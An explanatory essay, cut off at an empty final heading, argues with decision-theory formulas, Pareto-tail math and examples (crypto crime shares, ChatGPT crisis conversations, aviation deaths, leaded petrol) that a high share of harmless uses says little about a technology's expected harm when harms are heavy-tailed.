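# Why the share of beneficial uses misleads when a technology's harms are heavy-tailed

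## Claims about the share of good uses, and what is inferred from them

Defenders of a technology often cite the share of its uses that do no harm. For example, nearly all flights land safely, most cryptocurrency payments are lawful, and most questions to a chatbot are innocent. These claims are usually true, but the damage a technology does depends on the size of the harms as well as their number, and for some technologies a few accidents or attacks cause most of the damage. Statisticians call such harms heavy-tailed, meaning that large ones are rare, but their frequency falls so slowly with size that a few can outweigh all the rest. Whether a high share of good uses can still justify a favourable verdict on such a technology is a question for decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

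A use is one act of using a technology, such as a flight, a transaction, a year of running a reactor or a conversation. The share of good uses is the number of harmless or beneficial uses divided by the number of all uses. Harm is any loss that a use causes someone, in life, health, money or rights. Expected harm is the size of the harm in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, added up over all outcomes. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5,000 has an expected harm of $5. An accident is unintended harm, such as a crash, and misuse is deliberate harm, such as a theft.

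### Three public claims

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from practices it bans to systems it leaves unregulated. The European Commission's page about the law places the "vast majority of AI systems currently used in the EU" in the lowest level, minimal or no risk, and gives spam filters and AI-enabled video games as examples. The Commission is counting systems, so a spam filter that sorts mail for millions of people counts once, as does a hiring program that a single company runs. It gives no figure for "vast majority" and does not explain the basis for the claim. A system's level depends on what the system is for, not on what has gone wrong with it.

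Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments on public ledgers, estimates each year how much money reaches addresses it links to crime. For 2025 it counted at least $154 billion, 162% more than the year before, according to Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025*. This record sum is less than 1% of what TodayOnChain, summarising the same research, calls attributed transaction volume, which implies a total above $15.4 trillion. *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record*, from the rival firm TRM Labs, puts the 2025 figure at $158 billion, or 1.2% of attributed volume, which implies a total of about $13 trillion. The two firms' shares fall on opposite sides of 1% mainly because they divide by different volumes.

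The estimates also change. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), Chainalysis said it expected its latest estimate of the criminal share to rise over time, although past rates had stayed below 1%. That edition also began to include suspected criminal activity for some types of crime, whereas earlier totals counted only activity with documented links to crime.

The $154 billion is money received, not a sum of losses. *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto* (Garcia, 2026) gives the Asia Times figure of $104 billion for the part received by entities under sanctions, a category that grew by 694% in a year and includes recipients in Russia and Iran. When a sanctioned company takes payment for a cargo, nobody has lost the price of the cargo. The harm, if there is any, lies in whatever the sanctions were meant to prevent, and it could be much smaller or much larger than the payment.

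The third claim is about the share of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of those who use the chatbot in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The post describes mental health conversations that raise safety concerns as "extremely rare" and gives no total number of users. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) puts the total at more than 800 million a week, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people. In *ChatGPT: OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions*, heise online mistook the share of users for a share of conversations and so arrived at 1.2 million conversations.

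These 1.2 million people are in distress, but ChatGPT has not necessarily harmed them, and it may have helped some. Estimating how many were harmed would require knowing how often the chatbot answers badly and what happens afterwards. OpenAI reports that in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, its new model behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. But the company chose cases that were likely to draw out bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Multiplying the 9% failure rate by 1.2 million people would therefore not give a meaningful estimate of harm.

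False alarms are another problem, which OpenAI acknowledges. To catch a useful part of the real cases, its detection system has to flag some conversations wrongly, and because real cases are so rare, these errors can make up a large share of the total. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand would add about 0.1% through errors alone, two-thirds of the published 0.15%. The post does not give the actual false-alarm rate, and the system must also miss some real cases, so the true share could be higher or lower than 0.15%.

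### From the share to the verdict

None of these organisations sets out a full argument from its figure to a verdict on the technology. The argument is familiar all the same, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Most uses of the technology are harmless or good.
2. A technology is the sum of its uses, so its value is the sum of their values.
3. Therefore the technology is good on balance, or at any rate needs little restraint.

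The argument is invalid as it stands. Suppose that 999 uses in every thousand each bring a benefit worth $1 and the remaining one does $5,000 of damage. Both premises hold, yet every thousand uses leave the world $4,001 worse off. The argument also needs the premise that **the harms are not so much larger than the benefits that they outweigh them despite being rarer**. This premise is easy to leave out because it holds for so much of ordinary life. For example, the harm of a bad haircut is about the same size as the benefit of a good one, so someone who knows that a barber gives 99 good haircuts in a hundred knows most of what matters about the barber.

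The second premise, that a technology is the sum of its uses, can also be disputed. Some harms belong to no single use, as when a whole industry comes to depend on one piece of software and can no longer work without it. But the main problem is the missing premise about size, because without it the conclusion doesn't follow even if the second premise is true.

Saying that a technology "needs little restraint" claims more than that it is good on balance. A technology can be good on balance and still have a few harmful uses that could be prevented by a rule that imposes little burden, in which case it would be better with the rule. The Commission's page states that most AI systems pose limited to no risk, but that certain systems "create risks that we must address", and it lists nine prohibited practices. The Commission sensibly treats the harmlessness of most systems as a reason to leave only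 those systems alone.

In the cryptocurrency debate, those who play down the harm tend to cite the illicit share, while those who stress it tend to cite the total. TRM Labs reported the highest illicit total it had ever recorded, but drew reassurance from a fall in the share from 1.3% to 1.2%. Transparency International U.S. (2026) cited TRM's $158 billion figure and noted the falling share, but called the scale significant. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory*, which objects to gaps in proposed legislation, refers to services "laundering billions" for terrorists, rogue states and cartels, and gives no percentage. Neither kind of figure is enough for an overall verdict, because the total leaves out the benefits and the share leaves out how large the harms and benefits are.

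People use the same percentage to support quite different claims, which causes part of the confusion. One claim is that the technology is good on balance. The percentage alone can never establish this, because it leaves out how large the benefits and harms are.

Another inference is that a typical user is harmless. A high share of good uses comes close to proving this if it is a share of users, but the cryptocurrency figure is a share of dollars. The fraction of cryptocurrency owners who do anything wrong could be far below 1% if a few sanctioned traders move most of the illicit money, or higher if many small fraudsters do.

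People also cite the share of good uses to show that a restriction would burden mostly innocent people. This usually follows too, as long as the restriction applies to everyone equally. But the share doesn't determine how heavy the burden is or what the restriction achieves. Almost every passenger who puts a bag through an airport scanner is innocent, and few people think this alone is a case against scanning bags.

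A defender of a technology can therefore be right about the typical user and about whom a rule would burden, but wrong about whether the technology does more good than harm. The inference from the first two claims to the third is easy to miss when the same percentage is cited for all three.

### Why percentages persuade

*Proportion Dominance* (Bartels, 2006) begins with an invented television debate about a social programme. An opponent complains that the programme costs $1.2 billion a year and benefits only 4% of Americans. A supporter replies that it costs the average taxpayer about $9 and benefits 12 million people. Psychologists use the term "proportion dominance" for a tendency to give a proportion more weight than the absolute number behind it, sometimes to the point of preferring the option that does less good.

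*The affect heuristic* (Slovic et al., 2007) describes a small experiment by Paul Slovic that shows this effect. He asked separate groups how strongly they would support buying new airport-safety equipment, on a scale from 0 to 20. One group read that the equipment would save 150 lives. The others read that it would save 98%, 95%, 90% or 85% of 150 lives. Support averaged 10.4 for saving 150 lives and 13.6 for saving 98% of them, or 147 lives. Support for saving 85%, about 128 lives, averaged 10.9, but only the 98% and 95% groups differed from the 150-lives group by a statistically significant margin.

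Slovic and his co-authors' explanation is that a percentage has a built-in scale. Everyone knows that it runs from 0 to 100, so 98% is plainly near the top. The number 150 has no such scale, so people know that saving 150 lives is good but have nothing to compare it with. When they are given both kinds of quantity, they rely on the one that is easier to judge.

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked 162 University of Oregon students to imagine a small country deciding whether to send a water-purification plane to Rwandan refugee camps. The plane could keep about 1,500 disease victims alive each day wherever it went. It would meet a further 45% of the need for clean water in a camp of 11,000 people, but only a further 2% in a camp of 250,000. Even students who did not believe that the plane would save more lives in the small camp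 chose to send it 93% of the time when the camp was small and 59% of the time when it was large.

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the 1997 experiments with 4,799 participants in all. They replicated the water plane result in both attempts. The other experiment had students compare aid to a small or a large camp with programmes for jobs or roads at home. Its result reversed in all three attempts, with participants preferring to save the smaller proportion. Proportion dominance is therefore real, but it depends a good deal on how the experimenter asks the question.

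The preference for higher proportions also weakens when people can see the numbers side by side. In another part of the 1997 study, students ranked three medical treatments after being told how many lives each would save and how many people the disease killed. More than 60% ranked them by lives saved and about 16% by proportion. Bartels found the preference more persistent. He gave 44 students pairs of programmes, one saving 225 people out of 300 and the other 230 out of 920, and 48% of the responses still favoured the higher proportion, which saved five fewer people. Mata (2016), in *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, asked participants to choose between options such as saving 10 people out of 10 and saving 11 out of 100. They chose the higher proportion in 35% of such problems, compared with 62% when both options saved ten. Those who chose to save one fewer person tended to answer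 faster and do worse on a separate reasoning task.

The effect is strongest when people see one percentage with no other quantity beside it, and most public claims about technology resemble this, so 99% looks close to perfect. But these experiments were about rescuing people, and none asked participants to judge a technology by its share of harmful uses, so it is only a plausible guess that the effect extends to technology. Research on how people see their own risk is slightly more relevant. Price and Matthews (2009), in *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, found that people think themselves less likely to suffer a health threat when more people face it, even if the experimenter has told them the probability. If this also holds for technology, a service with 800 million users will feel safer to each of them than a small one with the same risk.

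## Why the share of good uses does not determine expected harm

A short formula makes the missing premise about size exact. Suppose people use a technology N times and a fraction q of those uses do harm. A good use brings an average benefit b, and a harmful use does an average harm h, with both in the same unit, such as dollars. There are then (1 − q)N good uses and qN harmful ones, and the technology's net value W is

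W = N[(1 − q)b − qh]

The share of good uses is 1 − q, and b and h are the sizes that it leaves out.

Setting W to zero and solving for q gives the break-even share, the fraction of harmful uses at which benefits and harms cancel:

q* = b/(b + h)

The technology does more good than harm when q is below q*. When h is much larger than b, q* is close to b/h, so if the harm is a thousand times the benefit, fewer than about one use in a thousand can be harmful. q* does not depend on N, so using the technology more changes the size of its net value but not its sign.

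Here are two invented technologies:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good uses | 99.9999% | 90% |
| Benefit of a good use | $1 | $1 |
| Harm of a harmful use | $10 million | $2 |
| Break-even share of harmful uses | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 3 |
| Average value of a use | −$9 | +$0.70 |

Ranking the two technologies by their share of good uses would favor Technology A, even though Technology B has the better average outcome. A does harm only once in a million uses, but each harm is $10 million, which averages to $10 per use and leaves A with a net loss of about $9 per use. B does harm 100,000 times as often and still gains an average of 70 cents per use. A would have to cut its harmful uses to a tenth to break even, while B could triple its harmful uses and still come out ahead.

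### When the share is enough

Dividing W by N and rearranging gives the average value of a use as b − q(b + h). If two technologies have the same b and h, the one with the smaller q is better, so the share of good uses ranks them correctly. The share also ranks one technology correctly across two different years if the benefit of a typical good use and the harm of a typical harmful use stay about the same.

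If harmful uses are rare and the benefit is steady, a fall in the harmful share, q, is an improvement unless the average harm per harmful use, h, has grown by a larger factor. For example, TRM Labs' illicit share fell from 1.3% to 1.2%, but a rise of a little over 8% in the average harm done by an illicit dollar would have cancelled that improvement.

For airlines, h changed much more than q between 2024 and 2025. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025, compared with 54 on 37.9 million in 2024. The share of flights without an accident rose slightly, from 99.99986% to 99.99987%. Deaths on board rose from 244 to 394, because the average accident killed 7.7 people instead of 4.5. IATA attributes more than 77% of the 2025 deaths to two crashes, Air India 171 (241 deaths) and PSA Airlines 5342 (64 deaths). One bad year is weak evidence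 that flying has become more dangerous, but the number of accidents in 2025 did not indicate how many people died that year.

A count of accidents can also make things look worse than they are. Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, notes that accidents on US domestic jets more than doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while those that killed more than half the passengers fell by a factor of eight. In these statistics, an accident is any event that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage, and most accidents kill nobody. Between 1987 and 2006, years with more accidents per departure tended, if anything, to have a slightly lower risk of death per flight (a correlation of −0.18).

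### Counts and average payoffs

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, has argued at length against treating the probability of an outcome as a measure of its average payoff. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, distinguishes binary forecasts, which are about whether something will happen, from payoffs, which depend on how large it turns out to be. He describes a trader who expects the market to rise but bets on a fall. The bet is consistent with the forecast because a fall, though unlikely, could be very large, so betting on it has the better average payoff.

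Taleb also imagines an investment that earns 1 − x² on a day when a price moves by x units, so it gains when the price moves by less than one unit and loses when it moves by more. In one week the price moves by one unit on five days and stays still on the other two, and the investment earns 2. In another week the price stays still for six days and moves by 5 units on the seventh. The average daily movement is 0.71 in both weeks, so a forecast that it would stay below 1 is correct both times. But the investment loses 18 in the second week, because the loss of 24 on the last day exceeds the six daily gains of 1. It makes money on six of seven days in the losing week, compared with two of seven in the profitable one.

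The bank Morgan Stanley made a similar mistake. According to Taleb, it correctly predicted a collapse in real estate in 2007, but took positions that would gain from a mild decline and lose from a severe one. It lost $10 billion.

Taleb claims that heavy tails widen the gap between counts and payoffs. To measure the gap, he looks only at outcomes above a threshold K. Someone who knows the probability p of such an outcome might estimate the expected harm from it as K times p, which treats every harm above the threshold as only just large enough to cross it. The correct figure uses the actual sizes. Suppose only one case in a thousand exceeds the threshold. If sizes follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), the correct figure is less than 10% above the estimate. In Taleb's example with a Pareto distribution, the standard model of heavy-tailed harm, it is 11 times the estimate.

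For a Pareto distribution, the ratio of the two figures is α/(α − 1), where α (alpha) is the tail index, which is smaller when the tail is heavier. The factor of 11 corresponds to an α of 1.1. The ratio is 1.5 when α is 3 and 2 when α is 2, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. It is the same at every threshold, whereas the Gaussian ratio shrinks towards 1 as the threshold rises.

So the claim is correct, although the gap is modest when the tail is only moderately heavy. The shortcut is also crude because it treats the smallest harm in the group as typical. Replacing K with the average harm above the threshold makes the product exactly right by definition, and the formula for W uses such an average, h. The formula still holds when tails are heavy, but h is then very hard to estimate from ordinary cases. The share of beneficial uses can also mislead without a heavy tail. Every harmful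 use of technology A does the same $10 million of damage, yet A still ranks above B by that share.

*The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) points out that as a distribution becomes more lopsided, fewer outcomes may exceed a threshold while those that do become larger. Taleb's earlier paper has formulas for one such case, the lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the average harm stays fixed while the parameter that controls the spread rises from 1 to 2. The share of cases that do more than the average harm falls from 31% to 16%, but their share of the total harm rises from 69% to 84%. A regulator who counted above-average harms would find that they had nearly halved, although expected harm had not changed.

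### The unit behind the percentage

A share also depends on what one counts. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) estimates that illicit entities received 1.2% of attributed volume, which covers transfers involving known services and wallets, but 2.7% of "available liquidity" in the same year. The firm approximates liquidity as the money leaving exchanges and similar services, which can then be spent, but elsewhere in the report it describes the same measure as money coming in.

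The two shares differ because the same money can change hands many times. Suppose $100 leaves an exchange, trading programs pass it around ten times, and $10 of it then reaches a swindler. The swindler has received about 1% of the volume but 10% of the money. TRM Labs warns that the percentage of total volume "can obscure the real risk picture". The newer measure is probably the better guide to how much usable money criminals obtain. Both shares have fallen since 2023, from 2.4% and 6.0% respectively, so the choice of measure affects the level much more than the trend.

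Changing the unit cannot change how much harm a technology does. Suppose each use of technology A consists of 100 clicks, and its maker starts counting clicks instead of uses. The share of good clicks is 99.999999%, which looks better than the share of good uses. But each click brings a benefit of only one cent, so the break-even share of harmful clicks is also 100 times smaller, about one in a billion. The technology still loses $9 for every 100 clicks. The formula gives the same net value in any unit as long as b and q refer to the same one. People go wrong when they switch to a smaller unit but judge the percentage by the standard they used for the larger one.

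Comparisons between technologies are less reliable, because a unit that suits one may not suit the other. *Is it safer to fly or drive?* (Evans, Frick and Schwing) cites the most widely quoted death rates as 0.6 per billion miles by air and 24 by road, which makes driving 40 times as dangerous per mile. Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament, gives deaths per 100 million passenger journeys. The rate for cars was 4 in each year from 1998 to 2000, and the rates for UK airlines were 0, 6 and 4, so flying was about as dangerous as driving per journey. The figures from the two sources don't match exactly, but the comparisons differ mainly because a flight covers hundreds of miles and most car journeys cover only a few.

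Evans and his co-authors also found that the two rates per mile used different units. The airline rate was passenger deaths per passenger mile, while the road rate was all deaths per vehicle mile, and a car carrying two people covers two passenger miles for every vehicle mile. They added that air travel competes with long drives on rural interstates rather than with driving on average roads, and that risk varies widely between drivers.

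Barnett's more basic objection to measuring risk per mile is that nearly all the danger of flying is in taking off and landing. Of the 15 fatal accidents on scheduled US domestic jet flights between 1987 and 2006, only one began at cruising altitude. A trip from Montreal to Vancouver with stops in Toronto and Calgary is therefore about three times as risky as a nonstop flight, but a rate per mile would make them look equally safe because they cover practically the same distance.

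Barnett prefers to measure aviation safety by the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight, which weights each crash by the proportion of passengers it kills. This is a sensible measure for a passenger who wants to know the risk of flying. It is less suitable for adding up aviation's total harm, because a crash that kills everyone on board counts the same whether the aircraft was full or half-empty.

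In the United States, the choice of unit no longer affects which form of transport is safest. In a study published in May 2026, Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University compared risks by mile, trip, hour, year and lifetime, and airline travel was the safest on every measure. The research centre that did the study receives money from Boeing, though AviationPros reports that the company took no part in it. AviationPros gives the death rates as 1.1 per 100 billion miles for commercial aviation and 6.9 per billion miles for cars and light trucks, which is more than 600 times as high.

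The margin still depends heavily on the unit. Avgeekery's *Embry-Riddle Aviation Safety Study Puts Viral Flying Fears Into Perspective*, an article on an enthusiasts' site, gives the study's rate per trip as one death in more than 97 million boardings. At 6.9 deaths per billion miles, a ten-mile drive carries a risk of about one in 14 million. That makes the drive about seven times as dangerous as the flight, rather than 600 times.

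### Growing scale and tiny harms

A technology's total harm is the number of uses (N) times the share that are harmful (q) times the average harm per harmful use (h), so it can grow while the harmful share stays the same or falls. In TRM Labs' figures, illicit cryptocurrency receipts rose from $73.3 billion in 2023 to $158 billion in 2025 while the illicit share halved, which implies that the total volume used to calculate the share more than quadrupled. Some of the increase in illicit receipts reflects new sanctions and better tracing, so illicit activity itself probably grew by less.

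When use of a technology grows and the share of good uses stays constant, the benefits grow at the same rate as the harms. If the technology is worth having at a small scale, the formula gives no reason to object to it at a large one. But scale matters when something else, such as the number of fraud investigators or hospital beds, does not grow as fast. It also matters to people who suffer the harm and get none of the benefit. And it can make an unlikely event likely. A single use of technology A has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but over a million independent uses the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

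Leaded petrol did harm in another way, because every tankful did a little damage to many people. Almost every tankful did what the driver wanted, and no single one made anyone noticeably ill, so anyone sorting uses into good and harmful would have counted nearly all of them as good. If each of N uses brings a benefit b and does harm c to other people, and no use does any larger harm, the net value is N(b − c), which is negative whenever c exceeds b. Suppose a tankful is worth $1 more to the driver than the unleaded alternative and does $2 of damage spread over a million people. Each of them loses only two ten-thousandths of a cent, so every use would be counted as good even though the technology does more harm than good.

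According to Our World in Data, people worried about the health effects of leaded petrol for much of the first half of the twentieth century, but others dismissed these worries for lack of evidence. The first clinical studies to show it was toxic to humans appeared in 1969. Japan became the first country to ban it completely in 1986, and Algeria became the last in 2021. In UN News' *End of leaded fuel use a ‘milestone for multilateralism’*, UN secretary-general António Guterres says the worldwide phase-out will prevent more than 1 million premature deaths a year.

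Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are a similar case. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. One can of hairspray made no measurable difference, and the damage came from all the CFCs people released over several decades.

Neither of these harms was heavy-tailed, because no small group of tankfuls or spray cans did most of the damage, so a search for the worst cases would have missed nearly all of it. Finding such harm requires carefully measuring the effects of ordinary use, for example by testing children's blood for lead.

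### Whether the share is incoherent or insufficient

Taleb concludes that in risk management "one should never operate in probability space". He and his co-authors write in the 2023 paper that skill at predicting whether a harm will exceed a threshold "provides no information" about the expected harm above it. If that were true, the share of good uses would be useless for estimating expected harm, as well as incomplete.

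The probability that harm exceeds a threshold can still be informative about expected harm. In a Pareto tail with a known α above 1, the expected harm above the threshold is that probability multiplied by a fixed number, so halving the probability halves the expected harm. The probability is uninformative only to someone who knows nothing about how the sizes of harms are distributed, though such ignorance is common.

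The 2023 paper is part of a longer dispute. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) criticised single-number forecasts for events such as pandemics. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) defended the forecasting tournaments that Tetlock helped make famous. They concede that the tournament questions had likelihoods of roughly 10% to 90%, and that nobody has tested whether the same methods work for much rarer events. But they argue that society cannot guard against every imaginable catastrophe, and that anyone who takes one danger seriously and dismisses another is already tacitly judging how probable they are.

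Tetlock and his co-authors ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic the next year from 1% to 10%. Taleb and his co-authors ask in return whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. Both questions are fair, because if the size of the harm stays the same, expected harm rises tenfold in the first case but only about 13% in the second, a change that would be small compared with the uncertainty about the size of a war.

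The share of good uses is therefore a coherent number if whoever cites it states the unit and what counts as harm. It is not enough to judge a technology, because a technology with any share below 100% could do either net good or net harm. Solving the formula for h shows that the technology does net harm when the average harmful use is more than (1 − q)/q times as bad as a good use is good. That factor is 9 when 90% of uses are good, and 999,999 when 99.9999% are. An accident in a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses could be a million times as bad as a good use of the laboratory is good, whereas the harm from a botched haircut is too limited to reach that ratio.

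## Heavy-tailed harm and why a good record reveals little of it

The natural way to estimate h, the average harm of a harmful use, is to average the harms so far. This works well when harms vary little in size, as with haircuts, but badly when they are heavy-tailed, because much of the true average can come from events larger than any that have happened yet.

### What makes a tail heavy

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers its largest values. In an exponential distribution, the chance of exceeding a given size falls by the same factor with every added unit. For example, if half of all harms exceed 1 unit, a quarter exceed 2 and an eighth exceed 3, and the pattern continues, only about one in 10^30 exceeds 100. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size eventually falls more slowly than in any exponential distribution.

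In a Pareto distribution, the chance falls by the same factor every time the size doubles. If m is the smallest harm and α the tail index, the chance that a harm X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

With an α of 1, one harm in 100 exceeds 100m and one in 200 exceeds 200m, a pattern scientists often call a power law.

The meanings of "heavy-tailed" and "fat-tailed" vary between fields. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of environmental economics, reserves "fat-tailed" for distributions whose tails eventually behave like a Pareto tail. All such distributions are heavy-tailed, but some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, are not fat-tailed. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) avoids the term "heavy tails" because of this ambiguity.

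A harm can be rare without being heavy-tailed. Technology A in the previous section does harm once in a million uses, but the damage is always $10 million, so the sizes have no tail. A distribution can also be lopsided without having a heavy tail. The exponential distribution has many small values and a few larger ones, and its mean is 44% above its median, but its large values stay close together. In the example above, harms over 1 unit exceed 1 unit by an average of 1.4 units, and harms over 100 units exceed 100 units by the same average. In a Pareto distribution, the average excess grows with the threshold. If α is 1.5, harms above any threshold average three times the threshold, so the next event to break a record will on average be three times as bad as the old record.

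Conte and Kelly suggest looking at records to judge how heavy a tail is. New records in the 100-metre dash are usually close to the old ones, which indicates a thin tail. The same is true of hurricane strength. Hurricane Patricia's central pressure in 2015 was only 1.1% lower than the previous record. But Katrina, the most damaging hurricane since 1980, did 10% more damage than the second most damaging, which did 44% more than the third. Damage depends on what a storm hits as well as on its strength, so a cause with a thin tail can have effects with a heavy one. When Conte and Kelly fitted a bell curve to the damage from American hurricanes, it implied that 1% of storms would do more than $31.1 billion of damage, but three of the last 71, or about 4%, had done so.

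### When one event makes up the total

Heavy tails also change how a very large total is likely to arise. Taleb gives the example of two people picked at random. If their heights add up to 4.1 metres, both are most likely about 2.05 metres tall. If their wealth adds up to $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000.

Comparing one event larger than 2K with two events each larger than K shows the difference. On a bell curve, the probability that two events both exceed three standard deviations is about 1.8 in a million, roughly 1,800 times the one-in-a-billion probability that a single event exceeds six. In an exponential distribution starting at zero, the two probabilities are equal, which is one reason it is a natural dividing line. In a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.5, the single event is more likely. The chance that two harms both exceed 100m is one in a million,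 while the chance that one harm exceeds 200m is about 354 in a million.

Probabilists call this the principle of a single big jump, or the catastrophe principle. For n independent harms with a total S and a largest member M, it says that

P(S > x) / P(M > x) → 1 as x grows

When the total harm is extremely large, the cause is almost certainly a single extremely large harm. The heavy-tailed distributions in common use all have this property, but it applies only to totals far above the usual ones. A typical year's total can still come from many ordinary harms, particularly if the tail is only moderately heavy.

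Insurers care about this because pooling risk works best when a bad year consists of many moderate claims. If a bad year is more likely to consist of one enormous claim, adding customers gives little protection, and Taleb advises insurers never to write a contract without an upper limit where a catastrophe is possible. Someone judging a technology faces the same difficulty. Ten years of small losses are a fair guide to an ordinary year but little evidence about a year with one enormous loss, because that loss would not come from a larger number of ordinary accidents.

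### How much the worst events contribute

For a Pareto distribution, a short derivation gives the share of total harm that comes from the worst events. Let p be the fraction of harms that exceed x. The formula for the tail gives p = (m/x)^α, so x = m × p^(−1/α). As long as α is above 1, the average of the harms above x is x × α/(α − 1), the ratio from the previous section. Since every harm exceeds m, the average of all harms is m × α/(α − 1). The worst fraction p therefore supplies this share of the total:

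p × (x/m) = p^(1 − 1/α)

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* reaches the same result by integration and applies it to American wealth. With a tail index of about 1.1, the richest 20% of people would hold about 86% of the wealth. The table gives some values for harms, with an exponential distribution for comparison.

| Distribution of harms | Share from worst 20% | Share from worst 1% | Share from worst 0.01% |
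|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 52% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 45% | 10% | 1% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 58% | 22% | 5% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 86% | 66% | 43% |

The worst fifth of harms accounts for more of the total in an exponential distribution than in a Pareto distribution with an α of 2. A large share from the worst fifth is therefore poor evidence of a heavy tail, and the Pareto distribution's heavier tail shows only among more extreme harms. The 80/20 rule, under which a fifth of cases account for four-fifths of the total, corresponds to an α of about 1.16. At that value, the worst 1% of harms account for 53% of the total.

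These are fractions of the harmful uses, which may themselves be a small fraction of all uses. Suppose one use in a thousand does harm and α is 1.1. A safety programme that prevented every harmful use except the worst 1% would raise the share of good uses from 99.9% to 99.999% but leave 66% of the harm in place. A programme that prevented only the worst 1% would remove that 66% but raise the share of good uses only to 99.901%.

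### Infinite averages and real limits

The average harm in a Pareto distribution, m × α/(α − 1), is 3m when α is 1.5, 11m when it is 1.1 and 101m when it is 1.01. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

Any list of actual harms has a finite average, even when the mean of the underlying distribution is infinite. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that an infinite mean is a fact about repeated measurements. The averages differ enormously from one data set to the next and don't settle on a stable value. They also tend to rise as data accumulate, because the largest of n harms is typically about m × n^(1/α), which grows faster than n when α is below 1. With an α of 0.55, ten times as many events would typically include a worst event about 66 times as large, and the average would be between six and seven times as high.

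Real harms are finite, because an accident cannot kill more people than exist or destroy more property than people own. Conte and Kelly conclude that when an estimate implies an infinite mean or variance, an upper limit must still exist, and the data contain few or no observations near it.

Wars are a good example because their limit is known. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, studied 115 wars between 1816 and 1980, measuring each by its battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring countries. Their estimate corresponds to a tail index of about 0.7, low enough for an infinite mean, although the measure cannot exceed 10,000. The worst war in the data, between Paraguay and Bolivia in the 1930s, reached 382. With a limit of 10,000, the fitted curve gives an average for wars in the tail about three times as high as with a limit of 382. We cannot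 tell from the list of wars which limit is closer to the truth.

If α is below 1 and the limit is far above the smallest harm, the average grows roughly in proportion to the limit raised to the power 1 − α. With an α of 0.55, one estimate for the cost of nuclear accidents, raising the limit tenfold multiplies the average by about 2.8. The limit matters much less when the tail is lighter. If the limit starts at a million times the smallest harm, raising it tenfold adds 16% to the average when α is 1, 6% when α is 1.1 and less than 0.1% when α is 1.5.

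A limit makes the average finite, but when α is well below 1, its value depends mostly on where the analyst puts the limit. Two people with the same records could disagree about expected harm by a factor of eight because one thinks the worst possible accident is a hundred times as bad as the other does. The same problem arises in welfare economics, where some models of climate change produce an infinite expected loss.

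### What a clean record leaves open

A record with no disasters is the simplest to interpret. Suppose each use has the same small probability r of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of getting through n uses without one is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−rn), which is 5% when rn is about 3. If r were higher than 3/n, there would be a more than 95% chance of a disaster by now. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on r, and often call this the rule of three.

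After a million clean uses, the bound is three disasters per million uses. If a disaster costs $10 million, the clean record is consistent with an expected harm of up to $30 per use. Technology A, which brings a benefit of $1 and an expected harm of $10 per use, would have a 37% chance of getting through its first million uses without a disaster, and its share of good uses would then be 100%. The maker of a technology with the same benefit and the same size of disaster would need about 30 million clean uses to show, at this level of confidence, that the technology is worth having, because its disaster rate would have to be below about one in 10 million.

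The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate. Someone who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely would expect a rate of about 1/n after n clean uses, which gives $10 per use instead of $30. Someone who understands how the technology works may have good reasons to expect much less than that, though the count of clean uses alone cannot justify the lower figure. For example, we can conclude that a paper clip will not destroy a city without watching millions of people use one.

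The calculation also assumes that the uses are independent and that future uses will resemble past ones. A million flights in calm weather are little evidence of how a plane handles storms, and we learn nothing about whether a lock stops burglars by watching a million honest people use it. If past uses were easier or more alike than future ones will be, the true bound is higher than 3/n.

Heavy tails make this worse, because nobody knows how large the missing disaster would be. The same million clean uses are equally compatible with three disasters per million costing $10 billion each, an expected harm of $30,000 per use. The bound on the rate stays the same, but the bound on expected harm rises in proportion to the assumed size of the disaster. A clean record therefore puts no limit on expected harm unless the size of a disaster is also limited.

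### Averages that usually run low

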